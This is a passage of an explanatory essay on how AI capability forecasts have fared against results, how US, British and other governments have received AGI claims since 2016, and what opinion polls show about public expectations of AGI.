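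A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Todd's figure of 53% would require eight of the 15, so it may come from another model or a later set, since the organisers keep adding problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, also gives a figure of 53%, but nothing links it to Todd's. It is the best model's score on medium problems, and the best score on hard ones was zero.

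The 33% is the safer figure because its problem set is clear, and the institute says the question can no longer resolve below it. The experts' 2026 forecast of 14% was therefore too low, but with 15 problems the difference is only about three correct answers. The same reader added that earlier models had already solved three problems between them, although none had solved more than one.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon are a weaker example than Todd suggests. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median predictions of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude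 Mythos, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd writes that AI reached the expected 3 hours in April, perhaps meaning the model's release date, since METR published the measurement in May. The result passed the public's forecast but fell just short of the other two. Those two also looked likely to prove too low, since AI needed only a little more progress in the remaining seven months to beat them. Some respondents may have seen METR's result before they answered.

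In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an employee of METR, which measures AI capabilities, wrote that their forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" after about a month.

### The mathematics claim of September 2026

The widest gap between forecast and apparent outcome is in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

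In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd wrote that as of 24 October 2026 nobody had formally validated the result, and that doing so could take several years. The 2054 forecast can't be counted as failed until mathematicians have checked the proof, because a long proof can contain an error that takes experts months to find.

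LEAP had asked a similar question with a lower bar. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panel of five mathematicians would decide the answer. OpenAI's announcement therefore does not settle this question either.

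If the proof holds, the researchers' median date was 28 years too late, while LEAP's 60% forecast will look reasonable. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt had predicted such a result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd also says that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, but this too rests on claims by OpenAI.

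It is easy to judge a forecast wrong too soon. In January 2026 the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A run of new theorems then seemed to prove the prediction wrong, but the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* examines the case more closely and finds it more ambiguous.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd used results like these to compare how several groups' forecasts fared over the 18 months to October 2026. He judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were too optimistic, but "only a little". He suggests that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

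AI companies' revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had passed $100 billion by July. Even the AI 2027 scenario projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd chose the questions and graded his own forecasts. He also had a position to defend, because in March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. To his credit, he reports that two of his formal forecasts were much too slow, while three gave ranges that included the result. He thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

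His ranking of superforecasters below experts matches the results on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, so it does not depend only on his choices. His verdict on company heads is less secure. It is a rule of thumb that allows their predictions to take up to three times as long as they said. At three times the length, Dario Amodei's January 2025 forecast of "two or three years" until models were better than people at almost everything would stretch to between 2031 and 2034. A one-year delay hardly matters for a benchmark, but the same proportional error would put AGI several years later than the company heads predicted.

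### Adding when the trend multiplies

Todd attributes part of his error to a tendency to treat a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%. If scores grow by a constant factor, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. The table starts with a score that has risen from 2% to 4% in six months, and compares a forecaster who adds two points every six months with one who doubles the score.

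| Months | Adding 2 points | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 6% | 8% |
| 18 | 8% | 16% |
| 24 | 10% | 32% |
| 30 | 12% | 64% |

The two forecasts differ by only two points after a year, so the mistake would be hard to see in the first results. Eighteen months later they differ by 52 points. Doubling cannot continue either, since the next step would be 128%, and progress has to slow as scores approach 100%. The mistake therefore distorts a forecast most when AI has just begun to solve any of the problems, which is also when people make forecasts about a new benchmark.

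The MATH forecasts of 2021 missed for a different reason. Linear growth from 6.9% to the forecast of just over 50% in 2025 would give about 17% in June 2022, while growth by a constant factor would give about 11%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for that date, which is closer to constant-factor growth, so they already expected the gains to get bigger. They missed because a single model, Google's Minerva, achieved nearly four years of predicted progress at once.

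Todd gives two more reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible, but the faster trend continued. He also expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

### Growth, jobs and AGI

Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds none. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks the prediction that AI would improve very fast was clearly correct, but he questions the prediction that it will transform the world, asking where the growth and the job losses are.

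There are some exceptions. Murphy and colleagues report the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for about half of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from spending on equipment and software, not from what people produced with AI. Murphy and colleagues describe the overall effect on employment as small, but cite evidence of significant declines in entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. At the 15 largest technology companies, the share of new hires with no more than a year's experience fell from 15% in 2023 to 7% in late 2025, when LEAP asked its forecasters about it. They disagreed about how much of the fall was due to AI.

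Low use is one reason high scores have had little effect. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters expected but still a small share. If AI made those tasks 20% more productive, output would rise by only about 1%. The success of the economic forecasts is less impressive than it sounds and gives little guide to the 2030s, because GDP growth and employment usually change slowly, and someone who predicts no change will be right in most years.

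High benchmark scores do not show when AGI will arrive either. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns an answer a computer can check, but few jobs consist of questions like that. Forecasters who had expected AI to win olympiad gold only once it could do most other intellectual work should now expect AGI much sooner, but those who thought of mathematics as a separate skill, as chess turned out to be, have less reason to change their dates.

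LEAP's experts have changed their view of AI's wider effects only slightly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%, about the same probabilities they had given the olympiad gold.

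## How governments and security professionals have received AGI claims since 2016

In 2016 the White House expected AGI to take decades. By late 2024 a commission advising the US Congress was calling for a crash programme to build it before China did. Officials have since disagreed about when AGI will arrive, sometimes within the same government.

### The White House and JASON, 2016 and 2017

In October 2016, the Obama White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. *Preparing for the Future* defined general AI as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It reported a consensus among private-sector experts that nobody would achieve this for "at least decades", and a committee of federal technology officials agreed.

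OSTP's reasoning drew partly on earlier failed predictions. In a footnote, it mentioned a "long history of excessive optimism about AI" and gave two examples. Computers had needed forty years, not ten, to fulfil Simon's 1957 prediction about chess, and machine translation had become usable only in the previous several years. OSTP also warned against inferring broad ability from success at one task. The founders' failed forecasts therefore still had some influence on a government almost sixty years later, though officials also relied on the experts they consulted.

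According to the same footnote, expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. Since 2030 was only fourteen years off in 2016, the consensus was less complete than the main text suggested. OSTP also wrote that most of the 95 dated predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied had put AI within the next twenty years, a stronger pattern than the pair had reported.

OSTP concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, partly because it thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on more distant ones.

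OSTP asked researchers how a government could tell that AGI was getting closer. Some suggested watching for a single system that could handle broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that did all the routine housework as well as a person. Others suggested looking for one method that replaced several. Many mentioned transfer learning, in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models now do all these language tasks with one method, but robots still cannot match people at the full range of housework. An official who followed this list would have good reason to expect AGI sooner than they did in 2016, but could not use it to work out a date.

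OSTP recommended that officials monitor such milestones at home and abroad, and that companies tell the government when they were likely to reach one soon. It recognized that monitoring would get harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

People who expected more from AI disagreed about the OSTP report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called it "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) objected to a passage saying that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison, and suspected that OSTP had chosen the milder one to avoid alarming the public.

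Three months later the Pentagon received similar advice from JASON, a group of independent scientists who study technical questions for the US government. The Pentagon's research office believed that building machines able to cope with unpredictable surroundings would require a science of general intelligence, and it asked JASON four yes-or-no questions about whether that science was advancing. One was whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) answered "Generally speaking, no", because AI was still advancing separately in each field.

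JASON saw a revolution in deep learning but no sign of one in AGI. It recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI research "modest" and give more support to AI that helps people do their work. It added that most computer scientists considered warnings of an existential threat "at best uninformed".

Part of JASON's advice now looks mistaken. It thought deep learning might affect AGI only modestly, but the language models that later persuaded some officials that AGI was near are deep neural networks. JASON relied on unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, even though it observed that by then only large organisations with huge datasets and many processors could do the most advanced research.

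JASON could also be too optimistic about narrow AI. In its summary, it claimed that policy held back self-driving vehicles more than technology did. In a later chapter, it more realistically expected driverless military vehicles to take at least another decade of difficult work. A vehicle has to cope with snow, old lane markings left on the road and windblown garbage cans. If only the first truck in a convoy has a driver, a traffic light may change when half the convoy has passed.

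### Superintelligence reaches heads of government, 2023

Heads of government began to talk about machines that surpass people after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After meeting AI company heads in 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI. President Joe Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". O'Shaughnessy (2023) collected these remarks in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, and thought politicians were giving a disputed forecast too much weight.

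In November 2023, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test advanced models. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, which warned that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. The declaration gave no date for AGI, so governments could sign it even if they disagreed about when AGI would arrive.

O'Shaughnessy's best evidence of harm was that officials had neglected existing AI systems. The White House had just negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI developers, but these applied only to models more powerful than any that existed, and largely exempted products people were already using. Altman likewise told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy also feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would lead to harsher restrictions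 on China's access to chips. He added that civil-rights groups would have no say if governments discussed AI mainly in security bodies such as the National Security Council.

His technical doubts have held up less well. When Altman said that OpenAI might not start training its next model for "some time", O'Shaughnessy took this as a sign that progress would need new breakthroughs to continue at the same pace. Models improved greatly within three years. But his complaint about the commitments doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, because a rule that covers only future models doesn't restrict current ones.

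### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on relations with China, published 32 recommendations. The top recommendation, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

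The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an AI initiative modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime project that built the first nuclear bomb (The Washington Times, 2024). The commission's version would rely more on private companies. A forum post, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), reproduces a clause recommending "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. A reader of the post asked how often anyone carries out such recommendations. A year later, Congress had not created such a programme.

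The atomic bomb was also a better-defined goal than AGI. In 1942 physicists understood how a chain reaction would release energy, and anyone would be able to tell whether a bomb had exploded. Researchers have no comparable theory of general intelligence and no agreed test for it, so a government could spend heavily on AGI without knowing how far it still had to go.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the proposal by arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. He also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to the military. His argument gives a reason to want AGI first if it is close, but doesn't show that it is close. Axios (2025) interviewed two other commissioners the following February and described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and little interest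 in regulating AI.

### Contradictory signals in 2025

In March 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, about AGI. Klein said that people from AI companies and government, who had previously expected AGI to take five to fifteen years, had been telling him to expect it in two or three. The interview was titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*.

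That title is overstated. LessWrong readers discussing the interview pointed out that Buchanan was describing the previous administration, and that a government is too large and divided to hold one view on the question. One of them argued that officials who believed AGI was near would have nationalised the companies or banned the work. But governments often fail to act on dangers they recognise, so their inaction is weak evidence of what Buchanan and his colleagues believed.

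In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) traced how the meaning of AGI also shifted during the conversation, from "doing basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" to replacing people in cognitively demanding jobs. He thought the second definition could describe a calculator. A government planning for the first would expect disruption in nearly every office, but it could respond to the second by helping workers in a few occupations.

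Salvaggio's title also goes beyond his evidence. He relied on the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which researchers answered a question about scaling up current methods without being asked for a date. In the same survey, 77% of the researchers preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, but this is a view about priorities.

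In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that when the European Union negotiated its current budget, officials expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026. Dozens of scientists later asked her to withdraw the claim, arguing that it was based on company heads' marketing rather than evidence. Her deadline is the end of 2026, but "approach human reasoning" is so vague that both sides will be able to say they were right.

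After GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, the White House rejected claims that AGI was near. David Sacks called AGI overhyped, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had now been effectively disproved. One disappointing model could not disprove it, because the dates given in most near-term predictions were still years away.

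Congress still prepared for the possibility of AGI. The annual defence policy act that became law in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to examine how advanced AI, including AGI, might develop and affect the military. Congress could order this study without believing that AGI was close, and a committee costs far less than a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

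China's public plans emphasize using AI more than reaching AGI by a certain year. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Chinese leaders may still think AGI is near without saying so publicly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek openly pursues AGI.

### Why security analysts distrust the dates

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) explained why the expected date of AGI matters so much to security officials. He was responding to Aschenbrenner, who had predicted AGI by 2027, said that the free world's survival was at stake, and was raising money for an investment fund based on the idea. Kannegieter argued that if AGI will settle the balance of power in three years, a government can justify almost anything to get it first. It might nationalise the laboratories, exclude foreign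 researchers or ban some large models. With ten more years, it could work on safety and build trust with rivals.

Kannegieter compared the danger to the domino theory, the Cold War belief that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. That belief helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War. He added that AGI in 2037 would still come far earlier than most surveyed researchers expected, so a person can reject the 2027 date without dismissing the subject.

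Kannegieter's technical objections have fared worse than this argument about policy. He wrote that language models could not reason, noting that the best of them had scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which humans averaged 84%. By February 2026 the best score on a harder version was roughly 85%, according to Sarma and colleagues, who are unsure how much of the gain reflects abstract reasoning. Kannegieter also saw no way to stop models from making up facts, and thought that an automated researcher would soon build new errors on top of old ones. He claimed only that 2027 was too early for AGI, not that AGI was impossible, and nobody can settle that claim until the end of 2027.

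Lindsay (2025), a specialist in cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, rejected AGI claims more sweepingly. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* put the chances of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He based this on the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 remark that computers "don't give a damn". Armies have sensors with a longer range than human eyesight, weapons that act faster than people and programs that fill in missing information, but Lindsay thinks that judgement about goals and values remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age.

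Suppose a commander must decide whether to sink a ship that may be carrying both weapons and refugees. A program can estimate the chance that each is aboard, but the estimate does not settle how many innocent deaths destroying the weapons would justify, and somebody has to be accountable for the decision.

This is a good reason to keep people in command, but it doesn't support a forecast well. A system could do most intellectual work without caring about the result, just as a chess program wins without wanting to. Lindsay's definition is also demanding, since it requires one system to exceed human abilities in every cognitive area. Even so, a probability near zero for 2041 leaves almost no room for error, and he concedes that a short essay cannot adequately address the philosophical questions behind that estimate.

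Lindsay is more persuasive about incentives. AI companies gain from safety rules that smaller competitors can't easily meet. Defence contractors and the offices that buy weapons gain when officials fear that China or Russia will win a race for superintelligence. He compares this with warnings of catastrophic cyberwar, which drew attention away from the less dramatic but constant problem of espionage.

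Lindsay would rather discuss ordinary dangers. Leaders might start a war because they expect AI to bring a quick victory, then find themselves in a long one. Officers might lose the habit of reading and thinking for themselves. He worried more about a crash in AI investment, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan, than about AGI.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that the pursuit of superintelligence was distracting the United States from adopting the AI it already had, and that China could gain an advantage by adopting AI first. JASON had described why adoption is difficult for armed forces. A commercial product that meets 80% of a need may sell well, but many military uses also require the other 20%. Models need regular retraining too, so the Pentagon cannot buy one and leave it unchanged for years.

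Adopting existing AI and preparing for AGI compete for money, but they overlap, because a defence ministry that learns to test, buy and update AI quickly will be in a better position if AGI arrives. A few published essays, mostly by academics, do not show what military officers and intelligence analysts generally believe about when AGI will arrive.

### Whether AGI forecasts started a race

Some critics blame warnings about AGI for pushing governments to compete. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was close wanted to slow the technology down but sped it up. He says they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

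Marcus's main example is a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. As Marcus tells it, Dario Amodei resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that operate without human control. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then signed a contract with OpenAI on looser terms. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. He thinks unreliable AI in war could kill many people, and that people may ignore the warning when AGI does arrive.

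The commission's call for a Manhattan Project supports Marcus's view, since it explicitly proposed a race to AGI. Optimistic forecasts also attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues observe, and may make what they predict happen sooner. But the dispute with Anthropic concerned surveillance and drones, which a defence department could want without believing in AGI. Company heads were also promising AGI, and they had far more money than their critics to publicise their claims.

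Belief in imminent AGI was not necessary for the AI race. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In August 2025 Sacks and Krishnan rejected the idea that AGI was near but still wanted America to lead in AI. The belief may, however, have made some officials more willing to fund the race or to take risks.

### Preparing without knowing the date

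Sarma and colleagues advise officials to spend less time deciding which forecast is right. Military planners prepare for a Chinese attack on Taiwan, or for terrorism on the scale of 11 September 2001, without first agreeing on the probability, because such events are plausible and the consequences would be severe. Sarma and colleagues would treat the arrival of AGI within a few years the same way.

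They argue for preparing early by comparing two mistakes. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have done nothing, developers may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and countries with better plans may gain an advantage. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began in the 2020s will have trained experts and built testing centres sooner than it had to, but both will have been useful in the meantime.

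The case against preparation is that it can also do harm. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. Large companies can afford to comply with badly designed rules, but start-ups may not be able to, and restrictions on open-source software could leave a few laboratories with even more power. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the prospect of a terrible enough catastrophe can seem to justify any amount of precaution.

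A simple calculation shows when the forecast matters. Suppose a measure costs *C*, brings a benefit *B* whether or not AGI arrives by 2030, and prevents further harm *L* if it does. The measure is worth taking if the probability of AGI by 2030 is greater than (*C* − *B*)/*L*. The figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit in any case | Harm prevented if AGI arrives | Worth taking if the probability is above |
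|---|---|---|---|---|
| A centre for testing AI models | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | $20 billion | 1% |
| A ban on publishing powerful models | $10 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion | 45% |

An official who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance and a colleague who gives it 30% should both build the centre and reject the ban. They need to resolve their disagreement only for measures with a threshold between those figures. But an extreme estimate of the danger can justify almost any policy. If someone claims that the ban would prevent $2 trillion of harm, its threshold falls below 0.5%.

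In 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified, and concluded that officials could largely set AGI aside. Sarma and colleagues, writing after forecasters had come to expect AGI much sooner, conclude that governments should begin useful preparations immediately.

They also recommend basing different decisions on different evidence. Security measures should respond to capabilities that AI systems have demonstrated. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it, so governments need access to new models before release. Officials should also ask whether a capability changes the real danger, since an attacker may face practical obstacles that a test leaves out.

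Governments can wait for evidence of lost jobs or falling wages before helping workers, but legislatures may need years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining. Governments should therefore expand these programs before workers need them. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady funding for research and computing, because stopping and restarting it whenever forecasts change wastes money.

Their advice about warning signs is harder to follow. They want governments to name events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Yet they caution against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI had already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on difficult benchmarks without any single result dramatically changing policy. The two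 pieces of advice are compatible if passing a threshold only obliges officials to review their plans, though officials can easily ignore such an obligation.

Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus were the primary drafters of their text. These models belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose technology the text assesses. Using them fits badly with their call for forecasters to be independent of such companies. It does not make the arguments wrong, since people checked the facts and readers can judge the arguments for themselves. But the balanced case for and against early preparation is weaker evidence of what RAND's security specialists think than if they had drafted it.

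### What moved officials in 2026

Early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI models had extensive knowledge of subjects such as hacking and biology but limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. That was out of date for hacking by the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their systems broke into real organisations during tests, and OpenAI had given a new model the highest cybersecurity risk rating in its own safety rules.

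In September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to Reuters. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

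Britain relied on testing more than on new laws. Its AI Security Institute examines advanced models before release, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill to regulate them. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

The American agreements use the word superintelligence, but they cover incidents, controls and audits, which would be useful however far off AGI is. Confident predictions of AGI within a few years had been common since 2024 but had not led to similar agreements. The timing therefore suggests that the incidents and test results influenced officials more than the forecasts did, but it does not prove this, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called that month for companies to pace the development of advanced AI. The effect on Trump was limited. On the day he signed the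 accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI, and the companies accepted no legally binding rules.

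## What missed dates have done to public belief

Polls do not clearly show that seventy years of missed dates have led most people to think AGI is far off or will never come. Many Americans expect human-level AI within a few years, but their answers change so much with the wording of the question that it is hard to say what they believe.

### How soon people expect AGI

In September and October 2025, the research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which wants tighter controls on advanced AI. The institute reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 49% expected "expert-level AI" within two years and 49% expected "superhuman AI" within five. It wrote that a majority thought expert-level AI was imminent, although 49% is just under half.

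Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the demanding description of expert-level AI that respondents read. Such an AI carries out research projects without guidance, treats patients as well as specialists do, manages a company's strategy for years and learns new skills by itself. Respondents also read that several large companies were working on it, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Someone with no previous opinion might well choose an early date after reading that. One of the answers was "Already exists", so the 49% may include people who thought expert-level AI had already arrived.

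In another American poll that year, just over 21% expected AGI before the end of the decade, according to Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025). Anyone who expects expert-level AI by late 2027 should also expect it by 2030, so this figure should have been the higher of the two. People may not have known what AGI meant, or may not have equated it with expert-level AI. Swedes were also doubtful. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), only 28.4% expected AGI, and they put it more than 20 years away.

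Two YouGov polls in 2025 produced answers that seem to contradict each other. In March, YouGov (2025) asked 1,132 American adults how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. Thirteen per cent said it already was, and another 47% thought it very or somewhat likely. In October, YouGov questioned 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central reported that 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Many people probably had no firm view and agreed with whichever statement they read, though opinion may have reversed in the seven months between the polls.

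People are more cautious when they think about particular jobs. In spring 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to compare AI with professionals at 22 activities, with each person shown a random 15 of them. The table gives the share who thought AI was at least about equal to the professionals, or would be in a decade.

| Activity | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
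| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% |

Respondents expected little change in ten years, except in driving. Only a third thought AI would run a business as well as professionals by 2036, yet half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents had expected a machine that could do this and much else by 2027. AI researchers' answers differed in a similar way when AI Impacts asked some of them about tasks and others about occupations.

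### The public and the experts

Until recently, ordinary people gave earlier dates than experts. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, found that the American public's combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2026. Researchers' answers to AI Impacts' first survey, combined in the same way, gave a 50% chance by 2061. In GovAI's survey, respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat later dates than others. In Walsh's 2017 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2061, and the median reader of an online article by 2039.

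The public then came to expect AGI even sooner. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, found that the median American expected "general intelligence" in AI within two years and human-level AI within five. The two-year date passed in 2025 without AGI, and half of the Future of Life Institute's sample that autumn still expected expert-level AI within two years. The questions and samples differed, so this does not prove that people had postponed the date, but it gives no sign that they had become more cautious after it passed. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) also found little change over a shorter period. In its American poll, 55% expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

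More recent evidence from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, suggests the opposite. In spring 2026, LEAP asked all its groups when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public also changed its mind less. Among members of the public who rated AI's likely importance in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating rose by only 0.07 on the ten-point scale.

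Experts have moved their dates much earlier since 2016, which accounts for some of the reversal. The event being forecast probably matters too, because an eight-hour software task is specific and dull, whereas "general intelligence" may bring to mind films, headlines or a chatbot that already seems clever. LEAP's public group also consists largely of people who had taken part in earlier research, and they may think harder about forecasts than most people who answer a poll. If missed AGI dates had made the public doubtful, the public should have given later dates than the experts in the older surveys as well.

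### Hype, speed and trust

None of these polls included a direct question about whether AI was overhyped. YouGov (2026) came close in February, when it found that most Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI. But people could think so either because they believe AI does less than companies promise or because they believe it does so much that it threatens their jobs.

Other answers suggest that the second worry is more common. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. By early June, 65% told YouGov (2026) that it was advancing too quickly, and only 1% said too slowly. People let down by promises of AGI would presumably have complained that progress was slow.

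In the two YouGov polls, the share of Americans who chose "skeptical" to describe their feelings about advances in AI fell from 44% in March 2025 to 38% a year later. With samples of about 1,100, sampling error alone could nearly explain the difference. The word is also ambiguous, since someone may distrust AI because they believe the predictions about it. When the Pew Research Center (2026) called Americans deeply sceptical of AI, it meant that more of them expected harm than benefit, and majorities in the same survey thought AI was advancing too quickly.

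Trust in AI companies has fallen, but the polls do not show that missed dates are the reason. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. The change in attitudes was especially strong among young adults, who had become more sceptical about AI's overall impact, businesses' use of it and its effect on jobs. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. These worries could lower trust even if company heads' predictions about AGI had all been right.

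### Experiments on dates and concern

In an experiment with 2,440 American adults, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a predicted date changes people's minds. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the study. Some participants formed a control group. The others read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with a randomly assigned timeline of 2026, 2030 or 2060. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the survey to March 2024, so the nearest date was about two years away.

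Menon and Zhang found that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job losses or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they did not support different policies.

Press accounts made the small differences sound more definite and disagreed about their direction. UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reported slightly more anxiety with shorter timelines. ScienceBlog wrote that people shrugged at a two-year warning and shrugged "a bit less" at a 36-year one. The published abstract supports neither claim as a general result. Both press accounts said that even the nearest date hardly changed people's estimates of when job losses would come.

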